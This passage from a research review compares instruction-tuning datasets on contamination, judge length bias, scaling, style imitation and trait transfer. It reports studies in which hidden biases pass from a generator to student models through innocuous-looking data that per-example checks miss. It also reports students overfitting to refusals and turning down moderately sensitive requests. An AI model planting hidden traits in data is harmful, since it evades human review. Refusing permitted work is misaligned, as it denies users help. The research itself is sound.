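A dataset has an advantage on any test that shares its tasks or style. Both GPT-3 and T5 scored higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark when trained on that dataset, and the effect of the rephrasings suggests that style was part of the reason.

Unnatural Instructions had some of the same advantage, because its fifteen prompt examples came from the Super-NaturalInstructions training set. LMentry is a fairer test of these two datasets, since neither took its tasks from it.

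The win-rate test also shares sources with some of the datasets. The Self-Instruct team wrote 252 of its 805 requests, and another 188 come from OpenAssistant's evaluation. The overlap may have helped the OpenAssistant model, but the model trained on Self-Instruct data won only 5.0% of its comparisons, so familiar requests evidently don't help much if the training answers are poor or very short.

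In the worst case, the training data contains the test itself. *OpenDataArena* traced the sources of 70 leading datasets and found a maths benchmark and a programming benchmark inside sets that other developers then reused. A developer who builds on such a set may not know that it contains test questions.

Test tasks can also leak less visibly, through the model that generates the data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues left OpenAI's newer models out of their test on the 119 tasks because those models had probably been trained on user data that included the tasks. One of those models, text-davinci-002, generated Unnatural Instructions. It is unclear whether any such exposure raised the dataset's score on the same benchmark.

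### Judges that favour long answers

Win rates are useful for open requests, but they depend heavily on answer length. Across the LLaMA 13B models, the correlation between a model's win rate and the average number of unique tokens in its answers was 0.96.

Answer length also explains the win rates better than whether people or models wrote the data. People wrote both Dolly and OpenAssistant, but OpenAssistant's answers are more than twice as long, and its win rate was 58.1%, compared with 13.7% for Dolly. OpenAssistant also easily beat Alpaca, whose model-generated answers average 65 tokens, while OpenAssistant's average 213.

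A correlation doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because longer answers may be more helpful. Human ratings give better evidence. Wang, Ivison and colleagues had 18 researchers and students mark answers to 332 requests as acceptable or not. They accepted more answers from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on the human mixture than from a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the larger mixture, but the smaller model scored higher in GPT-4's comparisons, 48.6% to 43.4%.

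Newer versions of the test report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Controlling for length can reverse a result. Ichinose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from two models and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model that wrote the training answers | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.5% | 41.4% |
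| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% | 47.9% |

Gemma's answers look much better before the correction and worse after it. A raw win rate is therefore weak evidence for choosing between a templated dataset with one-word answers and a generated one with long answers.

Long training answers help with some tasks whose scores don't depend on a judge's taste. In the *OpenDataArena* results, the correlation between the length of a dataset's answers and the resulting score was 0.81 for maths and −0.29 for programming.

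### Generators that people had already trained

In most tests of model-generated data against human data, both kinds depend on human work. OpenAI had already tuned text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 to follow instructions, partly with human-written answers and ratings, before anyone used them to generate data. GPT4-Alpaca's better results than Dolly's on open requests are therefore good evidence that distilling GPT-4 is cheap and effective, but not that human data is unnecessary.

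Self-Instruct is the clearest exception, because GPT-3 without instruction tuning wrote everything apart from the seed tasks. Its results are also the most mixed. The data slightly outperformed T0's when used to train GPT-3, but it was among the worst of the twelve datasets when used to train LLaMA 13B. The case for generated data over templated data is much weaker when the generator is untuned.

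### How scores change with more data

Honovich and colleagues trained models on between 250 and 64,000 examples and found that scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of examples. For $n$ examples, the score is approximately

$$s(n) = a + b \log_2 n$$

where $b$ is the number of points gained each time the data doubles. Going from 250 to 64,000 examples takes eight doublings, so the last 32,000 examples add about as much as the second 250 did. The pattern held for both templated and generated data.

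The plateau that Wang, Kordi and colleagues saw in human ratings after 16,000 instructions may not conflict with this formula. Going from 16,000 to the full 52,445 is fewer than two doublings, and a sample of 252 requests could easily miss a small gain. The results on the 119 research tasks are harder to reconcile with the formula, because improvement levelled off after only a few hundred instructions, though GPT-3 was a much larger model than T5 and may have needed fewer examples.

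Newer base models seem to need less data for general instruction following. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on increasing shares of HSS-Synth, their generated dataset for the humanities and social sciences. Most knowledge-based scores levelled off at about 23,000 examples, writing and social skills at about 46,000, and instruction following at about 76,000. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 on three base models and found no consistent advantage for the larger number.

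Specialized skills are different. The *OpenDataArena* researchers measured the efficiency of a dataset as the points gained per example:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{number of examples}}$$

A set of 1,000 examples that adds 5 points to a model's score is 25 times as efficient per example as a set of 100,000 that adds 20, but the larger set produces the better model. Results in maths and programming roughly followed this pattern. Very small, carefully chosen sets such as LIMA were the most efficient, but models trained on them often scored lower than models trained on large sets of good solutions. One small maths set even lowered the maths score of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three base models tested.

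### Results with newer base models

The main early comparisons used GPT-3, T5 and LLaMA, which are far weaker than later models. Harada and colleagues repeated part of the work with ten base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, using one prompt format, and tested them mostly without solved examples. Training on Alpaca or on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT, generally improved scores. Training on FLAN lowered scores on most tests. The exception was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that is also part of the FLAN data.

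This supports the earlier finding that templated data makes a poor general assistant, but the test put FLAN at a disadvantage. Harada and colleagues split FLAN into three parts and drew each from only two to five sources. Wei and colleagues had found that FLAN's benefit grew with the number of task types, and these samples lacked most of that variety. The samples also left out the lists of permitted answers that FLAN normally includes with classification tasks. The result therefore applies more to small, narrow samples of FLAN than to the full collection.

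Peng and colleagues tested larger sets, training Qwen3 8B on up to 230,000 examples from each of 15 datasets. Bonito was the closest to templated data, since it uses a small model that has learned from existing templates to write tasks about a given text. The table shows the scores for four of the eight abilities they measured and the average over all eight.

| Training data | Writing | Social questions | Following instructions | World knowledge (MMLU) | Average of eight |
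|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 61.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Bonito | 22.9 | 72.9 | 20.1 | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| Magpie | 42.6 | 68.5 | 42.9 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| HSS-Synth | 60.0 | 67.7 | 47.7 | 76.8 | 57.8 |

Training on Bonito gave the best score on the social questions, which have fixed answers, but lowered the scores for writing and for following instructions. Flan V2 showed much the same pattern in 2023, with strong results on multiple-choice questions and weak ones on open requests. Peng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to Bonito's weak generator, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Another possible cause is the length of Bonito's answers, which average 134 tokens, compared with 440 in Magpie and 1,635 in HSS-Synth. A model graded the writing, so answer length may also have influenced those scores.

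Templated data's advantage on MMLU did not carry over to Qwen3 8B. Training on Flan V2 had raised LLaMA 13B's score from 42.3 to 50.6. Qwen3 8B scored 77.1 before tuning and between 75.8 and 77.5 after training on each of the 15 datasets. A base model that strong apparently gains little on such questions from either kind of data.

Rankings of general-purpose datasets may not carry over from one base model to the next either. *OpenDataArena* ranked the same datasets by their results with Qwen2.5 and with Qwen3, then measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Agreement was 0.90 for maths but only 0.28 for programming and −0.32 for general tasks. The paper suggests that Qwen3 had already learned most of what the general datasets teach. The comparison also covered only datasets that ranked near the top, which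 makes agreement look weaker than it would across a mix of good and bad datasets. Even so, a developer choosing general instruction data for a new model can't rely on scores from an older one and would do better to run a small test on the new model first.

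## What habits and knowledge a model takes from each kind of data

Two models can get the same benchmark score after learning quite different things. With both kinds of data, a model quickly picks up the form of its training answers, including their length, their layout and when they refuse a request, but it gains factual knowledge much more slowly. The form itself is very different for one-word gold labels and a chatbot's long explanations.

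### Answer length

Average answer length ranges from 24 tokens in Unnatural Instructions to 358 in ShareGPT across the dozen datasets that Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared. Flan V2 averages 31, Alpaca 65 and GPT4-Alpaca 162. Every training answer ends with a special marker that counts in the loss like any other output token, so students learn when to stop and thus how long their answers should be.

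As a simplification, suppose a student learns a fixed probability $q$ of stopping at each position. The average length of its answers is then

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{q}$$

Responses average 31 tokens in Flan V2 and 162 in GPT4-Alpaca, which correspond to a 3.2% and a 0.6% chance of stopping at each position if that chance were constant. In a real model, the chance depends on the text so far. After training on Flan V2, it tends to be high once the model has given a bare answer, so the model may reply "negative" to someone who wanted to know what was wrong with a film. After training on GPT4-Alpaca, the model is more likely to continue with reasons and examples.

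Short answers also leave no room for reasoning steps. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested LLaMA 13B on school word problems, using solved examples that either showed the working or gave only the final answer. Training on chain-of-thought data raised the share of problems solved from 14.5% to 40% when the examples showed the working, and from 7% to 12.5% when they gave only the answer. Most of the gain therefore depended on writing out the steps.

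Six of the twelve datasets lowered the model's score on these problems even when the examples showed the working, and eight lowered its score on questions in other languages. The researchers suspect that the model partly forgot these skills, because many of the datasets contain few worked solutions and little text in other languages.

### Caution and refusals

A model also learns which requests to refuse from the answers in its training data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues gave their models prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. They also asked questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and counted the answers that were both true and informative. The table shows results for LLaMA 13B.

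| Training data | Average answer (tokens) | Toxic replies | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 61.4% | 33.4% |
| Dolly | 91 | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| OpenAssistant | 213 | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 89.3% | 22.4% |
| Alpaca | 65 | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 1.2% | 56.7% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 2.5% | 60.0% |

Replacing the answers in the Alpaca dataset with GPT-4's cut the trained model's toxic replies from 58.1% to 1.2%. GPT-4 itself gave toxic replies to 10.6% of the prompts. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect the trained model's rate is lower because models trained on GPT-4's answers overfit to refusals and turn down anything moderately sensitive, while GPT-4's own replies balance caution with helpfulness.

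A student model can also learn caution from answers written by people, as in OpenAssistant, which had nearly the same effect. The Self-Instruct data made LLaMA slightly more toxic. It was written by an untuned GPT-3, which had not been trained to refuse requests and so had no such habit to pass on.

### Choosing from a list

FLAN's classification prompts end with a list of permitted answers, so a model trained on them learns to choose an item from the list and copy it exactly. This habit accounts for much of the fall in the loss. Suppose a prompt lists three one-token answers, and the untuned model gives each a probability of 1 in 300 because it might write almost anything. Its loss on the correct answer is $\ln 300$, or about 5.7. If it learns only to pick one of the three at random, the loss falls to $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which is the most that learning to do the task can then remove.

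The habit of choosing from a list is useful whenever a program needs an answer in a fixed form. It helps little with open requests, which come without a list. A model trained this way can also use any cue that points to the right item, including accidental features of the template.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

One such cue is the grammar of the request. In a templated dataset, the same few sentence patterns appear with the same subject thousands of times, so a model may learn to associate the pattern with the subject and rely less on the words. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, first on data they built for the purpose and then on part of Flan V2.

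Their own data has 21,606 examples about facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a book belongs to. Each of 17 relations has its own sequence of parts of speech. The wording is deliberately vague so that it gives no hint of the subject. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. The researchers trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes to complete such sentences. They then changed the words, the structure or both, and also tried each fact with a sentence pattern from another subject.

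The table shows the share of correct completions from the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the sentence | Its usual pattern | A pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence but made almost no difference to the answer, as long as the pattern stayed the same. Putting a fact into another subject's pattern more than halved accuracy. The larger models did better on paraphrases, with 0.84 correct against 0.53 for the 1-billion-parameter model, but they did no better than the small model on patterns from other subjects.

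The design of the data probably exaggerates the problem. The wording is so vague that the sentence pattern is often the only clue to whether the model should name, say, a person's birthplace or occupation, whereas real instructions usually name the task. The experiment does show that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns.

To test Flan V2, Shaib and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on data that included it. They took tweets labelled by sentiment and tried each one with all the templates for that task and with those for other tasks. They counted a template as familiar for a tweet if the model labelled the tweet correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. When they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, accuracy was 0.85 for familiar templates and 0.48 for unfamiliar ones. With paraphrases, it was 0.59 and 0.24. The gaps were smaller on an inference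 dataset, where accuracy was 0.61 and 0.46 with synonyms, and 0.48 and 0.43 with paraphrases.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers sorted the templates by whether the model had already succeeded with them. A close rewording of a template that worked will usually do better than a close rewording of one that failed, whatever the reason for the original result. By the researchers' own standard, a model that relies on sentence structure should also do well when antonyms or random words destroy the meaning. On the tweets, OLMo scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, even with familiar templates.

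The clearest result is the model's drop from 0.85 on familiar templates reworded with synonyms to 0.59 on paraphrases of the same templates. This shows the model was sensitive to unfamiliar structure on a task it had trained on. GPT-4o had a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar templates, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained on Flan V2. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying sentence structure within each subject, which ten similar templates per dataset may not do.

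### Learning ChatGPT's style

Model-generated answers are longer and more varied, but they can hide a different weakness. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations and answers, collected from ShareGPT and other public sources. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model wrote which.

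The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general exam questions, the students did no better than the same models before training, and sometimes did worse. Using more ChatGPT data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The researchers attribute the difference to style. They compared each student model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. They also compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first, to show how closely a perfect imitator would match.

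| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

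In one example, ChatGPT and the student model were asked to explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while everything in the student model's was wrong. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject could easily miss the student model's errors.

LLaMA did much better with narrower training, which used only short factual questions and answers. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 of these in the style of Natural Questions.

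| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed nearly two thirds of the gap for the larger model. Some of this gain may come from the format of the answers. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded one, and the targeted data consists of answers a few words long. A student model trained on conversations may give the right answer in a full sentence and be marked wrong. The scores therefore probably overstate both the harm from the broad data and the knowledge gained from the targeted data.

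### Replies to the imitation study

Wang, Ivison and colleagues, writing at about the same time, agreed that the available data couldn't make open models as good as the best commercial ones. But they thought imitation could still improve open models a lot if the data covered a wide enough range of skills. In their tests, training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by 7 points, while Gudibande and colleagues found no gain on the same benchmark from similar data.

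Most of this disagreement disappears when the prompts are the same. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved examples in their MMLU prompts. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested their models with and without solved examples, and the gain from ShareGPT shrank to 1.3 points with five examples.

| Training data for LLaMA 13B | MMLU, no solved examples | MMLU, five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 46.4 |
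| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 47.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 51.2 |

Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the test requires. The ShareGPT model seems to have learned mostly the same thing from its training data, which would explain why its advantage disappeared when the examples were added. Flan V2 still gave a gain of 4.8 points with the examples, perhaps because so much of its data consists of multiple-choice questions.

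Programming results also fit the view that targeted data improves a skill more than other data does. Training LLaMA 13B on Code-Alpaca raised the share of problems it solved at the first attempt from 16.2% to 21.3%, while training it on ShareGPT left the share almost unchanged at 16.1%.

### Training on written-out reasoning

Distillation has since brought much larger gains on tasks where the student model can reach the answer in steps. A long calculation, for example, consists of small steps that the student can mostly do already, and a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, shows how to put them together. Such working can't supply a fact that the student doesn't know, such as who directed a film.

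*OpenDataArena* reports a 58.5-point gain in maths for Llama 3.1 8B. Yu, Liang and colleagues found that their student models improved even when the solutions were wrong.

Such gains go far beyond style, so the title of Gudibande and colleagues' paper seems too sweeping. The gains are still consistent with the paper's finding about targeted data, since a large set of maths solutions is targeted at maths. They are weaker evidence that a student model can copy a generator's general knowledge.

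Reasoning traces may also change behaviour unrelated to accuracy. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found stereotyped content in 10.5% of answers to ordinary prompts from students of reasoning models, compared with 4.91% for standard instruction-tuned models. Toxicity was only slightly higher in the students, at 20.28% compared with 17.72%, and they leaked private information less often. These are averages, so they can't show whether the traces themselves caused the differences.

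### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can take on traits of the model that generated its training data, even when the data seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment to find out when the effect occurs. They gave a generator a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved a certain animal. They had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discarded any output that contained anything else. Then they trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

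In one version, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. But the effect depended on how they trained it. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is one of the model's original weight matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared dimension $r$ is called the rank. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and had disappeared by rank 512. It didn't appear when the researchers trained every weight in the model.

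The preference also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in half its answers had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers tested it without a system prompt, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues conclude that traits spread unreliably this way.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference. The system prompt shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a roughly constant direction:

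$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

where $h$ is the activations and the average is over many requests $x$. This shift makes the model talk about the animal, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student that trains on the numbers finds that a similar shift helps to predict them, and the preference for the animal comes with it. When the researchers removed the shift that the student had learned, over half of the trait disappeared.

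The explanation also predicts which traits pass to students. Adding $v$ to an untuned Qwen model didn't change its preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Students learned the shift when trained with Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update for each parameter separately, but not with plain gradient descent.

It is less certain that the generator and student must be the same model. Blank and colleagues argue that the effect doesn't cross between models because each represents concepts differently. Their main evidence is indirect, since they tested whether one model's shift helped predict another's text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained students directly and found that preferences passed between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and designs. The effect's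 strength sometimes changed greatly when the two models swapped roles.

Ordinary text may carry traits more easily than artificial data such as number lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference can pass to a model through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even when the sentences contradict it. Draganov and colleagues had a biased generator write concise answers to general requests and removed every mention of the bias, but the answers still passed the bias on to models from other companies.

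The text in that case did contain some clues. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, averaged the embeddings of whole datasets and could often identify the general topic of the bias. For example, answers from a version of GPT-4.1 that favoured the United Kingdom leaned towards words such as "telly" and "bloke". This pattern isn't visible in any single answer, so checking examples one at a time doesn't catch it.

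Ordinary instruction data can also pass on opinions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained pairs of generators to share the values of opposing groups of people, then had them answer general-knowledge and common-sense questions. Students trained on those answers moved towards their generator's values, although the data contained no opinion questions. *Imprinting* (2026), which studies how distillation can shift a student's behaviour, uses a stricter set-up. Its generators differ in their willingness to accept harmful requests, but each student trains on correct answers to the same science and maths questions, so differences in subject or accuracy cannot explain any change.

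A model trained on model-generated answers may pick up unintended habits from the model that wrote them, even when the answers are correct and look harmless. Templated data mostly avoids this problem because its gold labels don't come from a single generator, although human labellers have their own biases.

### Whether tuning teaches form or knowledge

LIMA concludes from the success of its 1,000 training examples that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis.

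A good deal of evidence supports the idea that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model style rather than knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its style but not its knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work showing that tuning mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic words. Other researchers have made pretrained models follow instructions with a careful prompt and no further training.

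Critics such as Lambert and Raghavendra et al. argue that the hypothesis is incomplete. If a model already had an ability, they reason, a little training should bring it out in full, but scores on many tasks keep rising through much longer training.

Part of the dispute is about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task well:

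$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$ when given access to a model with weights $\theta$. The program includes any training data, prompt or weight changes it needs. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find.

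Experiments with three open models covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of 400 Alpaca examples, was enough for strong performance. But a model that had only been pretrained typically required a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach its best scores. After the developers' own later training, a far shorter program reached the same scores.

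The result supports LIMA's claim that a small amount of data can bring out a great deal from a model. But a gigabyte is far more than anyone needs to describe a format, so the critics are probably right that the best results depend on more than style. The hypothesis seems to explain well how models learn to hold a conversation, but to predict poorly how far training can improve their mathematics.

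### Model-written and human-written answers

It is still unclear whether student models learn more easily from model-written answers than from human-written ones. The best evidence that they do is the *Shape of Thought* result described earlier, in which flawed model-written reasoning could be better training data than correct human-written reasoning.

ChatGPT's consistency may also help a student model learn its style, since a student can learn regular habits from few examples. When ChatGPT used a list in one answer, it used one 83% of the time in a second answer to the same request, and the lengths of the two answers had a correlation of 0.67. A crowd of human writers would probably vary more, though Gudibande and colleagues didn't measure this.

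Comparisons between whole datasets are less helpful. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues added GPT-written data to their human mixture, human judges found the resulting models much better, and the researchers concluded that human-written datasets were lacking. But four fifths of the examples in the human mixture came from Flan V2 and the chain-of-thought data, which have short answers, so much of the benefit may have come from longer answers. To separate the effect of length from the effect of who wrote the answers, researchers would need people and a model to answer the same requests at the same length and with similar accuracy.

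### Unfamiliar facts and invention

Training a student model on facts it hasn't already learned may teach it to make things up. Suppose a generator correctly gives the year of an obscure battle, and the student assigns equal probability to ten years. The student can lower its loss by memorizing the correct year or by learning to give a plausible year whenever someone asks when a battle took place. If it learns to guess, it will confidently give a year for the next unfamiliar battle and be right about one time in ten.

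Gudibande and colleagues raise this as a reason not to train a model to imitate a much stronger one. They credit the idea to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, among others, and didn't test it themselves. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites two 2024 studies as evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more.

Human-labelled data carries this risk too. FLAN includes factual questions that the model must answer from memory, and its gold labels were fixed before anyone knew which model would train on them, so some of the answers will be new to any given student. A student that copies a generator's admissions of ignorance may learn to decline questions it could have answered and still guess at others, because those admissions reflect what the generator doesn't know.

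The misconception test appears to show the opposite, since training on GPT-4's answers raised LLaMA 13B's share of true and informative answers from 23.6% to 56.7%. But the test covers widespread false beliefs, which a model can learn to avoid by being more careful. It is weak evidence about obscure facts, where a student model can only guess.

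## Combining human and model work in one dataset

Wang, Ivison and colleagues made their mixtures by joining whole datasets, which leaves each example unchanged. In other methods, people supply the part of each example that they do best or have already done, and a model supplies the rest.

### Human templates and inputs, model answers

FLAN has plenty of prompts, but many of its answers are only a word long. One remedy is to keep the prompts and have a strong model answer them in full. Microsoft's Orca made this approach well known in 2023. OpenOrca, an open dataset of the same kind, takes its prompts from the FLAN collection and its answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ma and colleagues count 4.2 million instances in it.

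In the CommitmentBank row about the exercise bike, the templated output is "No". A model that has to explain its answer might write that the speaker can't say she enjoys the bike, that this contradicts the claim, and that the answer is therefore no. The loss then covers perhaps thirty tokens of reasoning that the student model can reuse on other inputs.

The gold label can still filter out wrong answers, but with three possible answers, a model that guesses will pass a third of the time. The method also doesn't change coverage, because the requests are the same.

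### Human labels, model-written templates

A model can also write the templates, while the answers come from the labelled data. *DYNOSAUR* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to do this for 2,911 English datasets on Hugging Face. GPT-3.5 receives a dataset's name, description and columns, along with a few rows, then writes an instruction and names the input and output columns. For a dataset of Project Gutenberg e-books, for example, the instruction might be to generate a title for a passage, with "text" as the input column and "title" as the output column. Software then fills in the template from each row, so GPT-3.5 writes each instruction only once and never writes an answer.

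The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 both with and without the dataset's description. Including the description keeps the tasks close to what the dataset's makers intended. Without it, GPT-3.5 has only the columns to work from, and might use a question-answering dataset for a task such as writing an article from its title. Software then removed tasks that named a missing column, had several output columns, or used the same column for input and output. It also added a list of permitted answers to every task with fewer than ten distinct outputs. Leaving out these lists lowered the test score by 2.6 points for a T5 model and 4.2 points for LLaMA 7B, which supports FLAN's decision to include them.

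Of the 13,610 tasks that GPT-3.5 wrote, 5,740 were valid and distinct. With up to 200 rows each, they yielded 801,900 instances for about $11.50. Crowdworkers judged 84% of a sample of 200 completely correct, compared with 54% for Self-Instruct, although different people judged the two samples.

Templates that take little work to write can still introduce serious errors. Another Gutenberg task asks for the year a book was published and uses the date-of-issue column as the answer. In Project Gutenberg's catalogue, that column normally records when the e-book went online, so a Victorian novel would probably get a date after 1970. The error would affect almost every row, and nobody would notice it from the column names alone.

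Yin and colleagues compared samples of similar size by training two models on each and testing them on the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Training data | Examples | T5 3B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 36.6 | 39.0 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,000 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| FLAN | 67,000 | 34.6 | 40.4 |
| P3 | 67,000 | 38.9 | 38.2 |
| Dynosaur | 67,000 | 40.4 | 41.2 |
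| Super-NaturalInstructions | 68,000 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| Dynosaur and Super-NaturalInstructions | 135,000 | 44.1 | 43.2 |

Dynosaur did better than FLAN and P3, which use human-written templates. This may be because Dynosaur draws on many more source datasets, more than because of who wrote the templates. To test the effect of the templates alone, GPT-3.5 could write new ones for FLAN's 62 datasets.

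The results on everyday requests are less encouraging. Crowdworkers compared LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca alone with a version trained on both Alpaca and Dynosaur. They found the combined version more helpful in 18.7% of cases and the Alpaca-only version more helpful in 22.2%, with ties in the rest. The gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding the labelled data improved the assistant.

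### Human text as the answer

FLAN's inverted templates use human text as the output, but they pair the same request with thousands of different texts. In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) had a model write a separate instruction for each text. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia and 10,000 pages from a web collection. To keep the web pages varied, they sorted the collection into 10,000 groups by embedding and took the page closest to the centre of each.

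The researchers asked text-davinci-003 what instruction each text could answer. Half of the prompts asked for a formal instruction, 30% for an informal message to a chatbot and 20% for a search query. The researchers added a hint about length, such as "Respond briefly", to almost a third of the examples. Another 12,739 examples came from question-and-answer sites, how-to guides and existing language tasks with long outputs.

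A well-written passage can still be a poor answer to the instruction generated for it. For example, one passage describes the second round of African qualifying matches for the 2006 football World Cup, but its generated instruction is "Explain the 2006 FIFA World Cup qualification process." Because the passage covers only one continent, a student model trained on this example learns to answer broad questions only partially.

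Köksal and colleagues found that their models beat FLAN-T5 and Alpaca by more than 35% on long-text tasks held out of training. They scored the outputs with METEOR, which, like ROUGE-L, compares them with a human reference. A model trained mostly on short labels was bound to do badly on long-text tasks, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of answer length than about the effect of human writing.

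A newer comparison is much less favourable. Peng and colleagues rebuilt the method with a Qwen3 generator and trained three base models on the resulting data. The table shows each model's average score across the eight abilities they tested.

| Base model | Untuned | Documents as answers | HSS-Synth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4 | 37.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49.7 | 43.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.7 | 37.6 | 57.8 |

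Using documents as answers helped the weakest base model slightly and made both stronger ones considerably worse. One likely reason is that nobody wrote the documents in reply to a request. When the generator answered the same instructions, its answers had an average similarity of only 0.20 to the documents. The documents' wording was also harder for the student models to predict. A model had already cleaned up the documents, so this isn't a pure test of human writing.

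HSS-Synth uses the same documents only as source material for the generator's own answers. This now looks like the better use of human texts for a developer who has a good collection of them and a strong generator.

### Human requests, model answers

People know what they want to ask, and models can write long answers cheaply, so a dataset can pair human requests with model answers. Ma and colleagues compared this approach with Magpie, in which a model writes both the requests and the answers. They used the roughly 454,000 LMSYS-Chat-1M requests described earlier, with the new answers from Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B. Each request is the first message of a conversation that was not flagged as toxic.

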